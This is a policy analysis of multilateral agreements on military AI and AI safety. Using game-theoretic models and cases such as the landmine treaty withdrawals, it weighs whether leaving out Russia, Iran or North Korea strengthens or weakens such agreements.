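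Analysts disagree about how much the resolution achieved. RSIS called it a key platform for continued dialogue. ORF, an Indian think tank, called it a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments would limit (*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, 2026). ORF's view fits the vote better, because the states that would have to change their behaviour all withheld their support and the resolution guarantees only that the subject returns to the Assembly's agenda next session.

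The ratings below are judgements about how much each country's conduct affects the aim, which can differ from how much its signature would help.

| Aim | Type of goal | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the safety of advanced models | Single best effort | Little | Very little | Very little |
| No release of a dangerous frontier model | Weakest link among a few developers | Little for now | Very little | Very little |
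| Preventing misuse, such as cyberattacks | Weakest link | A lot | A lot | A lot |
| Careful and lawful use in battle | Aggregate effort | A lot | Some, mainly through drone exports | Little so far |
| Avoiding accidental escalation | Weakest link in each pair of rivals | A lot | A lot | A lot |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Weakest link among nine states | Most of all | None unless it builds a weapon | A lot |

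## When does leaving states out make an agreement stronger?

Leaving a state out can make an agreement stronger if every member must follow the same rule, that state wants a much weaker rule than the others, and it could otherwise block the text. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions came close to meeting these conditions. The AI summits mostly don't, because no participating country has a veto.

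### The least enthusiastic party

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal, writing about fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, proposed a "law of the least ambitious program". When every significant party has to consent, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". According to Hovi and Sprinz in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, the law assumes that decisions need unanimity and that governments judge options by their expected consequences and care only about their own gains.

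Underdal knew that reluctant governments sometimes change their positions. During EU talks in the 1980s on pollution from large combustion plants, Britain was the least ambitious country. It gave way after other members isolated it by compensating its former partners. In 1998 Underdal narrowed the law to "pivotal" parties, those an agreement can't do without. Even the United States was not pivotal to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which took effect after Washington repudiated it.

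Hovi and Sprinz also point out that, under consensus, a single enthusiastic member can stop the others from weakening a strict rule once it exists. The order of voting matters too. Suppose one government wants a strict rule and another wants a mild one, but both would prefer either rule to none. If they vote on the mild rule first, the stricter government can veto it, knowing that the other will accept the strict rule next.

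### Why start small?

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) uses similar reasoning to ask which states an agreement should admit, and when. Gilligan (2004) explains the model in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* with 11 states that pollute the same body of water, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. Members vote by simple majority on one limit for everybody, so the member in the middle gets its way. That is the sixth state if all 11 join, but the third if only the five most willing join, which makes the limit much stricter. The founders should therefore begin with the committed states and admit others as they become willing to accept the stricter limit.

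Leaving out one state can greatly increase the total restraint an agreement produces. Suppose five states are discussing restraint in military AI, measured on a scale where zero is what each would do without an agreement. The most each would accept is 9, 8, 7, 6 and 1, respectively. If they need consensus on one common rule, all five accept 1, for a total of 5. If they leave out the last state, the other four accept 6, for a total of 24.

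| Members, by the most each would accept | Common rule | Total restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 6, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 9, 8, 7, 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 9, 8, 7 | 7 | 21 |
| 9, 8 | 8 | 16 |

Leaving out a second state lowers the total. The remaining three each contribute one more point, but the group loses the six points that the excluded state would have contributed. So the argument supports leaving out an outlier, but not preferring small groups in general.

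The example assumes that the others keep to 6 whatever the outsider does, and that every state's restraint counts equally. If the fifth state had an enormous army, its restraint might count for more, but it would have to count for over 20 times as much as any other state's for the agreement of five to be stronger.

Some aims depend on the least restrained state, not on the total restraint across all states. Human control of nuclear weapons is one of these weakest-link goals. The lowest level of restraint is 1 if all five states are in the agreement and 0 if the fifth is left out. Leaving a state out makes a weakest-link problem worse, even though it makes the text stricter.

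### Gilligan's reply: let states promise different things

The example also assumes that all members follow one common rule, and Gilligan argues that the trade-off depends on this assumption. If each of the five states could instead promise the most it was willing to do, the total would be 31, and leaving out the last state would reduce it to 30. He gives the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a real case, since its members did not all have to cut their emissions to the same level.

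His own model has more bargaining in it. Each state *i* has a level of pollution *z* that it would choose for itself, and it wants everyone else to pollute nothing. If *x* is what a state actually emits, its utility is:

*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − Σ *x*ⱼ², summed over all the other states *j*.

One state proposes a list of members and a pollution limit for each. The treaty takes effect if every invited state accepts; otherwise another round begins, possibly with a new proposer. If a member cheats, the others go back to polluting freely for a period.

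In Gilligan's example, four states would each emit 1 without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to 2.182, although the fifth state cuts its own emissions only to 1.34. If the other four make a treaty without the fifth, the total is 3.465.

Part of that difference comes from the fifth state, which goes on emitting 2. The four willing states also cut less without it, so their combined emissions rise from about 0.84 to 1.465. When it takes part, its modest cut benefits each of them, and the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts in return. The fifth state is better off outside, where it gets cleaner water and gives up nothing. If military AI works at all like this, a government that dislikes restraint might not mind being left out.

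But the model makes inclusion look easier than it is. In the model, one refusal restarts negotiations for everyone, so an invited state can't decline and still benefit while the others go ahead. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, which matters here because any government can decline a REAIM text and still benefit if others endorse it. States in the model can also detect cheating, which is very hard with military software. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, notes that a trade-off could still appear later, as a regime takes in more members.

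It is also unclear which kind of agreement the AI texts are. The countries at Bletchley Park accepted that their policies might differ, which is the flexibility Gilligan recommends. But every state endorses the same wording, and governments can argue hard over a word such as "responsible" even when each may apply it in its own way.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

The trade-off should be sharpest for a ban, which is close to a single common rule. In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, working by consensus, tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

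Governments negotiated the landmine ban treaty in Oslo in September 1997. To take part fully, a government first had to support the aim of a ban, and the rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States attended and asked for exceptions, including one for the mines protecting South Korea. The other governments refused, and 122 states signed the treaty that December without the United States.

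Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After the convention's members failed in November 2006 to agree to negotiate a treaty, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo the following February. A conference in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008, without the United States, Russia or China attending.

A state kept out of negotiations can still influence them through its allies, as the United States did here. Several of its allies wanted to go on fighting alongside American forces, so the convention lets members join operations with countries that use cluster munitions.

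In 2011 the members of the older convention tried to agree on a weaker rule that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States, Russia and China supported it, but about 50 countries objected, many of them members of the new treaty, and the attempt failed. Here the consensus rule helped the more ambitious side, as Hovi and Sprinz would expect.

Both treaties required more of their members than anything the consensus forum had produced, but they do not show that the organisers had to exclude reluctant governments from the negotiations. In Oslo in 1997, removing their veto was enough, and the American delegation argued for exceptions and did not get them. The landmine treaty also has a weakness that the five-state example ignores, since several members bordering Russia have now left it.

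### Wassenaar, with Russia inside

Decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement need consensus, so one reluctant member can block them. The arrangement's 42 countries agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, and each then controls its own exports of the listed items. Russia has been a member since it began in 1996.

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have struggled to add important new items to its export control list. Russia is a member and must approve any additions, but many other members want to keep advanced technology away from it. Britain, France, Spain and others have acted outside the arrangement by introducing their own controls on items such as quantum computers. In September 2024 the United States did the same, and made exports easier to countries with equivalent rules. The EU added items of this kind to its common list in 2025.

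This supports Underdal's argument, since one member could hold up the group and the others got further without it. But acting separately made their controls less coordinated. The national lists appeared at different times, so an exporter could face a control in one country before its competitor did in another. Russia's membership has also benefited them, because the consensus rule that lets it block new controls also stops it from removing old ones.

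### Did the AI texts written without Russia go deeper?

Russia endorsed one AI summit text, the New Delhi declaration, so the obvious test is to compare it with earlier texts in the series. The table compares the Bletchley Declaration published by the UK government, the ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), and the New Delhi declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026).

| Subject | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
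|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from advanced models | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not | Severe risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight | Understanding "potential security aspects" remains important |
| Duties of developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | The same responsibility, with governments promoting credible outside evaluations | Recognition of "industry-led voluntary measures" |
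| Next step | Shared research and national policies based on risk | Thresholds for severe risk, with proposals to be developed before the Paris summit | A voluntary library of tools and benchmarks |

The texts agreed without Russia went deeper on safety, especially the one from Seoul. None of them was binding, but the ministers in Seoul set themselves the task of working out when a model becomes too dangerous without safeguards, and others could check whether they had done it. Governments took on no comparable task in New Delhi.

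The Seoul statement also lacked the support of China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but was "not part of the agreements" in Seoul (MLex, 2024). This fits the expected trade-off between a more demanding text and the number of endorsers, although China's reasons for staying out are unclear.

Russia is much harder to blame for the mildness of the New Delhi declaration. Daily Excelsior's *Top Putin aide to lead Russian delegation for AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin's aide Maxim Oreshkin was due to lead a large delegation there, so Russia took the event seriously. But there is no public evidence that it asked for weaker wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that EU governments had received a revised draft by 10 February, about a week before the summit. Most of the bargaining had probably happened by then.

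The United States is a more likely cause. It had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. The Oman Observer reported that in New Delhi the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", but his government endorsed the declaration. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported that India had delayed the text by a day to get as many signatories as possible. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the American endorsement in particular showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

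Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how the summits' focus had also shifted from AI safety towards economic development and the spread of the technology. This shift began in Paris, where governments agreed on no thresholds for severe risk even though Russia did not endorse the statement. The New Delhi declaration would probably have read much the same without Russia.

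A better AI example of the trade-off between breadth and depth involves none of the three states. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that no other country publicly signed on to the first version of the American Political Declaration, which included a nuclear measure. More than 50 signed on to the version without it. CNAS wanted the United States to keep adding members and also to seek agreement on the nuclear norms it had dropped, but those two aims may conflict.

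### A Coruña: smaller, and only partly deeper

The military summit in A Coruña is the hardest case to square with the idea that small groups make deeper commitments. The United States, China and many smaller countries did not endorse its text, even though it was voluntary, and it is unclear what the agreement gained without them.

REAIM's texts became more specific about everyday military practice between 2024 and 2026. In *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the Blueprint from Seoul, endorsers committed to further discussion of measures such as rigorous testing. The 2026 REAIM Pathways to Action set out what a defence ministry should do, such as building tests into its purchasing rules. It also warns that AI could advance faster than the methods for checking it.

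The summit went backwards on nuclear weapons, because the Pathways left out the Blueprint's clause on human control of decisions to use them. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) found that the Pathways took up only two of the five core recommendations from REAIM's own Global Commission. The three omitted were a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

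RSIS found the omission of nuclear language unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals. That may explain why nobody took up the idea of a binding agreement, but not why the Blueprint's voluntary wording disappeared. Britain and France both endorsed the Pathways, and a few months earlier they had repeated their own pledge in nearly the same words. Russia can't have vetoed the clause either, since it has endorsed none of the REAIM texts.

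There are two explanations for why so few states endorsed the declaration. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. That would be the ordinary trade-off, in which a more demanding text attracts fewer states. But delegates also said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitate to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). In that case, the summit lost endorsers for reasons unrelated to the text and did not get a stronger agreement in exchange.

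A Coruña also raises doubts about whether Russia is the outlier that the five-state example needs. In that example, the next most reluctant state would accept 6. If it would accept only 2, leaving out the last state would raise the total from 5 to 8, a much smaller gain. The United States may be that next state on some questions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) noted that the United States and other countries with advanced armed forces had resisted talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Leaving out Russia adds little depth if the United States would accept only slightly more.

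Russia can hold up the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that campaigners against landmines had to leave, and at the OSCE it has threatened to do so. At a REAIM summit, Russia could only argue and then refuse to endorse the text, as China did in Seoul. Hosts might weaken a draft in the hope of winning Russia over, but they could also decide that they don't need its signature.

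### Should hosts invite a state at war?

According to press reports, the Dutch and South Korean hosts left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine. They are not known to have argued that a text would be stronger without Russia, and their reported reason doesn't depend on that claim.

The case for leaving Russia out is easy to understand. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's aggression and demand that it withdraw its troops. A year later Russia was still attacking Ukrainian cities. Inviting its officials would have given them a platform to discuss responsible warfare, which Ukrainians might reasonably have seen as an insult. A Russian signature could have been worse than none, since the government could have cited it as proof of good conduct without changing anything at the front. And if a government can invade its neighbour and keep its place at every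 international meeting, other governments may conclude that invasion has few consequences.

The usual reply is that countries make arms control agreements with their enemies, often in the middle of wars. Richard Nixon signed the first agreements limiting strategic nuclear weapons in Moscow in May 1972, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles in 1987, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Even Ukraine and Russia agreed in July 2022, through the UN and Türkiye, to let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports.

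Those examples help Russia's case less than they seem to. In each, both sides took on specific obligations, and the talks would have been pointless without the enemy. A REAIM summit produces a voluntary text, so the hosts lose less by leaving Russia out, and more of what an invitation would give Russia is prestige. The moral case for excluding Russia is therefore stronger at such a summit than in talks on nuclear command systems or a crisis line, where Russia's participation is the purpose of the meeting.

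Consistency is a harder problem. No REAIM host is known to have refused the United States or Israel a place because of a war, and Russia can call that a double standard. Supporters of the hosts can answer that trying to annex a neighbour's territory is a different kind of act. That distinction is defensible, but the hosts have never publicly stated it as a rule, and it would not explain why Iran or North Korea was absent.

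Ukraine endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside Russia, which suggests some room for compromise. A host could also invite Russian officials to a technical session without giving a minister a place on the stage. No host is known to have said what Russia would have to do to be invited again.

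## When does an agreement weaken because rivals stay outside?

A rival outside an agreement can weaken it by making some members lose more from restraint than they gain. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty after Russia, which had never joined, invaded Ukraine. The invasion probably mattered more than Russia's absence from the treaty. The AI texts have so far required too little of their members for a rival's absence to weaken them much in this way.

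### Each member must do better inside

No outside authority can make a government keep most international promises, and a government can usually leave an agreement it no longer likes. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for agreements that are *self-enforcing*, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving. He was writing about pollution, where a country benefits from its neighbours' efforts even if it makes none itself. Both of his models indicated that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the problem.

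A small example shows how an outsider could break up an agreement on military AI. Suppose that restraint lowers a member's payoff by 5, through slower development and lost capability, and that each other member's restraint raises it by 2. In an agreement of four, each member has three restrained partners and gains 3 × 2 − 5 = 1.

Suppose that one of the four states shares a border with a fifth, which accepts no restraint. Holding back beside such a neighbour lowers the border state's net benefit by a further 2, to −1, so it leaves. The other three then have only two partners each, which puts them at −1 as well, and they leave too.

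| Situation | Ordinary member | Member bordering the fifth state |
|---|---|---|
| Four members, no exposed border | 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 | None |
| Four members, one beside the outsider | 1 | 3 × 2 − 5 − 2 = −1 |
| Three members, after the border state leaves | 2 × 2 − 5 = −1 | 0, outside |
| All five states restrained | 4 × 2 − 5 = 3 | 3 |

The outsider posed a problem only for the border state, but all four members left the agreement. Restraint benefits a member only if it has at least three partners, so a four-member agreement collapses when anyone leaves. In an agreement of ten, an ordinary member would gain 13 and the border state 11. Even if the border state left, the others would still gain 11 each.

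The example assumes that a state loses the benefit of its partners' restraint when it leaves, as it would if members promised restraint only towards each other. If everyone received the benefit, as with clean air, any of the original four could leave, keep the 6 it got from its partners and avoid its own loss of 5, so no state would stay for these gains alone.

Governments do stay in agreements that their rivals have not joined, so something else must keep them in. Leaving may damage a government's reputation. If that damage lowered the border state's payoff by 2, the state would rather stay at −1. Domestic law may also require a vote in parliament before a government can leave. The threat from an outside rival also varies by country, and Portugal has less to fear from Russia than Poland does. A state cares more about restraint next door than on another continent, so even a treaty with 160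 members can seem inadequate to a country whose one dangerous neighbour is outside it.

### Six withdrawals in eighteen months

The closest real case began in March 2025, when Lithuania left the convention on cluster munitions. That month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty, according to Liang's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (2025). Finland's prime minister took the same position in April. Withdrawal from either treaty takes effect after six months, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) confirms that all five countries have now left the landmine treaty.

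| Country | Treaty | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 2011 | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Landmines | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Landmines | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
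| Poland | Landmines | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Poland's reason is close to the worked example. Poland wrote in its notice, in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), that the treaty put it at a "grave disadvantage" because hostile actors might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Estonian foreign minister Margus Tsahkna argued that his country "must not impose unilateral restrictions on armaments that the adversary does not observe", as quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

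Lithuania was among the first to sign the cluster munitions convention, in December 2008, and hoped that the rest of the region would follow. It said in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024) that this hope had failed, and that one country, Russia, had stayed out, attacked Ukraine and used cluster munitions widely there. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland never joined either, so Lithuania had given up a weapon that its allies were free to keep.

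The other notices put more weight on how useful mines are. Latvia had destroyed its stockpile by 2010 but now thought that nothing else could replace mines, according to the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025). In the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), Finland wrote that it had to be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare", without naming Russia.

### Was it Russia's absence or its invasion?

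Russia was already outside the landmine treaty when all five countries joined. Finland and Poland joined in 2012, four years after Russian troops fought in Georgia. Russia's absence therefore did not stop them from joining, or make them leave over the next decade. The threat of invasion is what changed, and Latvia's notice dates the change to 24 February 2022.

The military argument for leaving the treaty doesn't depend much on whether Russia has mines. Estonia wanted mines to restrict the movement of an invading force, according to the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), and a minefield does that whether or not the invader has mines too. If Russia had joined the treaty, destroyed its mines and then invaded Ukraine, its neighbours would still have had this reason to leave.

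They would have had a weaker public case if Russia had joined the mine-ban treaty, though. Lithuania pointed out in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025) that Ukraine's membership had not protected it from Russian mines. As a member, Russia would at least have broken a promise by laying them, and Poland could not have complained that the two countries had different legal obligations.

It's also doubtful that membership would have restrained Russia for long, and a member that cheats can weaken an agreement as much as a state that never joined. The United States left the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

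But members sometimes stay in an agreement after another member violates it. In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russia, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, had violated it by using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops. None of the five countries has left the convention. Their armed forces want mines but show no sign of wanting chemical weapons, which may explain their decisions better than treaty membership does.

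Nor did the Russian threat make every neighbour leave. Norway borders Russia in the far north and is still in the landmine treaty.

The invasion probably would have caused most of these exits even if Russia had been a member, but Russia's absence made them easier to justify. In the worked example, the further loss of 2 should depend on how likely the outsider is to attack, as well as on whether it has joined.

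### Why the other members stayed

The collapse described in the worked example did not happen. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the landmine treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals, including the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which had joined in 2025. Brazil's gains from the treaty hardly depend on Poland, so Brazil had no reason to leave because Poland did. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counted 124 members of the cluster munitions convention a year and a half after Lithuania left it.

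The withdrawals still did some harm. Abramson reported that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce landmines again. When the remaining members met in December 2025, they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this wording was too weak. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reported that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals can't explain that figure, because the earliest took effect in the last days of the year.

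Reputation and domestic law did little to stop the five states from leaving the landmine treaty. Lithuania needed 85 votes in parliament to leave and got 107, with none against, according to Babel. In a statement to the other members, Estonia (2025) said its parliament approved the withdrawal on 4 June, 11 weeks after the ministers recommended it. The International Committee of the Red Cross' *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL* criticised Lithuania's earlier exit from the cluster munitions treaty. Less than four months after that exit took effect, Lithuania gave notice that it was leaving the landmine treaty too. By then other states were leaving with it, which probably made criticism easier to bear.

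The treaty's exit rule may have hurried them. A member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. This holds a country to the ban when it is most tempted to break it, but it also gives a government that fears an attack a reason to leave early. Ukraine, which is still a member, tried to "suspend" the treaty in July 2025 instead of withdrawing, but the other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension.

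Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, called this "remarkably bad faith" (quoted in Mines Action Canada, 2025). She argued that the treaty exists to limit how states fight if war comes, so a state shouldn't drop it when war looks possible. The five governments would reply that they joined the treaty when they thought an invasion unlikely.

### The "prisoner's dilemma" at A Coruña

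Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Waldersee at the military AI summit in February 2026 that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had accepted it. Suppose a state loses 5 by holding back and gains 6 when its rival holds back. If both hold back, each gets 1. But a state that refuses gets 6 instead of 1 if its rival holds back, and 0 instead of −5 if its rival doesn't. So both states refuse restraint and get 0 instead of 1.

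Brekelmans said that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, and his government still endorsed the summit's text. The dilemma is the same with China, which declined to endorse the text, and Russia, which may not have been invited, because it depends on what a rival does with its weapons rather than on whether it attends.

The comparison fits some measures badly. Testing improves an army's targeting software, so it may be worthwhile even if Russia does none. The dilemma is more serious for a rule that a person must approve each strike. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that can finish the attack alone then has an advantage over one that must wait for permission.

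Of the five countries that left the landmine treaty, Poland and the three Baltic states endorsed the first REAIM document in 2023 but not the A Coruña text. They may have wanted to avoid limiting their military options in both cases, but none of them is known to have said so. Finland, the fifth country, endorsed the A Coruña text.

### Losing authority without losing members

An agreement can also weaken while every member stays. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes what a coalition may do when it dislikes an international institution and can't change it from within. It may take the subject to an existing body with more favourable rules (regime shifting) or set up a new body (competitive regime creation). The coalition needs a realistic alternative whose rules or practices conflict with the old ones or change them substantially.

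In the 1980s, for example, rich countries wanted stronger patent rules but met resistance in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country had one vote. They moved the subject to the world trade negotiations, where developing countries had to accept the new rules or lose the benefit of lower tariffs. The older organisation kept its members but struggled to remain relevant, and was soon helping them comply with rules made elsewhere.

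Instead of REAIM, Russia could use the consensus bodies it prefers, and perhaps China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization. None of these is known to have adopted rules on military AI that conflict with REAIM's. Russia lacks the leverage that rich countries had over trade, because it has no comparable benefit to withhold from governments that prefer REAIM.

REAIM could itself count as the challenger to the older talks. Morse and Keohane treat the landmine and cluster munitions treaties as challenges to the older weapons convention, and Russia implies something similar about REAIM when it calls the summits divisive. So far, REAIM has mostly covered a wider subject than the older talks without contradicting them.

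*Varieties of contested multilateralism* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl, 2016) distinguishes governments that dislike an institution's policies from those that object to its political order. Russia's complaint about who writes the rules is an objection to the political order. A milder REAIM text would not address that complaint, and Russia might remain just as interested in building up another forum.

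*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that contesting an institution, for example by setting up a rival forum, can help cooperation in the long run, because the effort and expense involved show that a dissatisfied group is serious. If Russia and China spent money and diplomatic effort on their own military AI forum, the REAIM governments would have better reason to bargain with them than if the two countries submitted another critical paper at the UN.

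### Can a club become legitimate?

A selective group can gain legitimacy that it lacks at first. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a North Korean ship carrying missiles, but the authorities released it two days later because they had no legal basis for seizing its cargo. The next year the United States and ten partners set up the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement for intercepting shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials.

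By November 2012 the Proliferation Security Initiative had more than 100 participants, including Russia, but China, India, Brazil and South Africa were still outside. Morse and Keohane judged that its legitimacy seemed secure. The founders had worked within existing law and sought support from the Security Council, which passed a resolution on proliferation in 2004, with every reference to interdiction removed at China's insistence. North Korea's absence did not obviously harm the initiative, since stopping North Korean shipments was one of its aims.

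REAIM has partly followed this path. Its first two hosts have won growing support for their resolutions in the UN General Assembly, and Russia's criticism evidently did not deter many governments. But voting for a resolution is easier than changing how an army buys weapons, and REAIM's own endorsements fell over the same period. The United States also backed the Proliferation Security Initiative throughout its growth, but it declined to endorse REAIM's latest text.

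### Several forums, several standards

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether one central institution should govern AI or many separate ones. They worried that a central institution could be slow to adapt and "might break before it bends". Many separate institutions would all have to fail at once for the whole effort to fail. If REAIM collapsed, governments could still discuss autonomous weapons in the GGE and military AI more generally in the General Assembly.

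Having several forums also lets governments choose the one that suits them, a practice called forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues thought this could help or hurt. Campaigners against landmines used it to escape a deadlock. But a government can use it to calm critics at home by moving an awkward subject to a body that can do very little.

Separate forums may adopt contradictory rules. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace the chemicals it restricted with hydrofluorocarbons. Hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, so one environmental agreement made another's goal harder to reach. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a remedy.

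The standard of "human control" over weapons could weaken in the same way. Russia accepts the phrase but thinks that limits on a weapon's targets, area or duration can be enough to meet it. Suppose a forum Russia preferred adopted that definition while REAIM's endorsers developed a stricter one. An endorser that found the stricter definition inconvenient could cite the looser one to claim that its weapons were under human control, and REAIM would lose influence even though no state had withdrawn.

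The number of meetings is also a problem, especially for poorer countries. Cihon and colleagues noted that separate institutions force governments to divide their money and staff among more places. A foreign ministry with two disarmament officials can't properly follow REAIM, the GGE, the First Committee and the Disarmament Commission, so it may leave the drafting to richer states. That would lend some support to the complaint that a few countries write the rules.

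Bringing a reluctant power into a single agreement can also fail. Negotiators reduced the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later withdrew, leaving the other members with the weaker text.

### At what depth would members start to leave?

Non-binding principles may demand too little to make any state leave. In the worked example, the state beside the outsider loses 1 by staying. If the agreement required only a tenth as much of everyone, and every loss and gain shrank in proportion, that state would lose 0.1. By this calculation it would still gain by leaving, but a little embarrassment would be enough to keep it in.

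Suppose the state would lose 0.5 in reputation by leaving. It will then stay only if the agreement is less than half as demanding as the original. A shallow agreement therefore survives even though its terms are bad for the member most exposed to the outsider.

Governments probably find it less embarrassing to abandon an agreement that isn't binding, so less demanding commitments would be enough to make them give up on it. To leave the Ottawa landmine treaty, Poland had to notify the UN, explain itself and wait six months. The countries that endorsed the Call to Action but not the Pathways had to do none of this. Skipping a new text isn't the same as renouncing an old one, but a government that had lost interest could skip the new text without attracting much attention.

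Most of the present measures give rivals outside the agreement too little advantage to weaken it. Russia gains nothing on the battlefield when Spain names an official to coordinate its policy or the Netherlands reviews whether a weapon is lawful. Testing is more likely to help rivals because it can delay a weapon, but it also makes the weapon more reliable.

A rival's absence weakens an agreement when the agreement goes beyond light obligations and delays or removes a weapon that a member expects to need against that rival. The landmine ban became such an agreement for Finland and Poland once they took the possibility of a Russian invasion seriously. A firm requirement for a person to approve every strike could have the same effect on Ukraine, which has endorsed the Pathways and is fighting an army that jams its drones. A government in that position would probably leave its name on a non-binding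 text but stop following the rule.

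## Can an agreement be designed to hold while some states stay outside?

Governments can protect an agreement from states that stay outside it by letting them join later, penalizing them for staying out, letting members loosen their obligations if an outsider arms, settling narrow matters with a rival separately, or taking the text to the UN. Each approach has worked at least once. Penalizing outsiders has the best record, but it requires members to control something the outsiders want, and members have little left to withhold from Russia, Iran and North Korea.

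None of the three has stayed out of every agreement of this kind.

| Agreement or body | Rule for outsiders | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | Members restrict trade with them | Member | Member | Member since 1995 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Members may not trade certain chemicals with them | Member | Member | Never joined |
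| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states must ratify before it takes effect | Withdrew its ratification in 2023 | Signed but did not ratify | Never signed |
| Financial Action Task Force, on money laundering | Other countries' banks take precautions against blacklisted states | Membership suspended in 2023 | Blacklisted | Blacklisted |

### Letting others join later

Under open accession, a small group writes a text and other states can join afterwards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) grew this way. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain led the drafting and opened it for signature in 1968. China denounced it as a superpower scheme to keep a nuclear monopoly, a complaint much like Russia's about REAIM. France stayed out too, but both it and China joined in 1992.

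France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, and the treaty let both keep their nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan would have had to give theirs up, and they never joined. Waiting for outsiders to join seems to work best when the terms already suit them.

Some AI agreements have gained members by letting states outside the founding organization join. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 47 adherents to the AI recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Nine adherents, including Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine, are not OECD members. The Council of Europe went further with its AI convention, which its 46 member states drafted with the United States, Japan, Israel, Peru and several other non-members.

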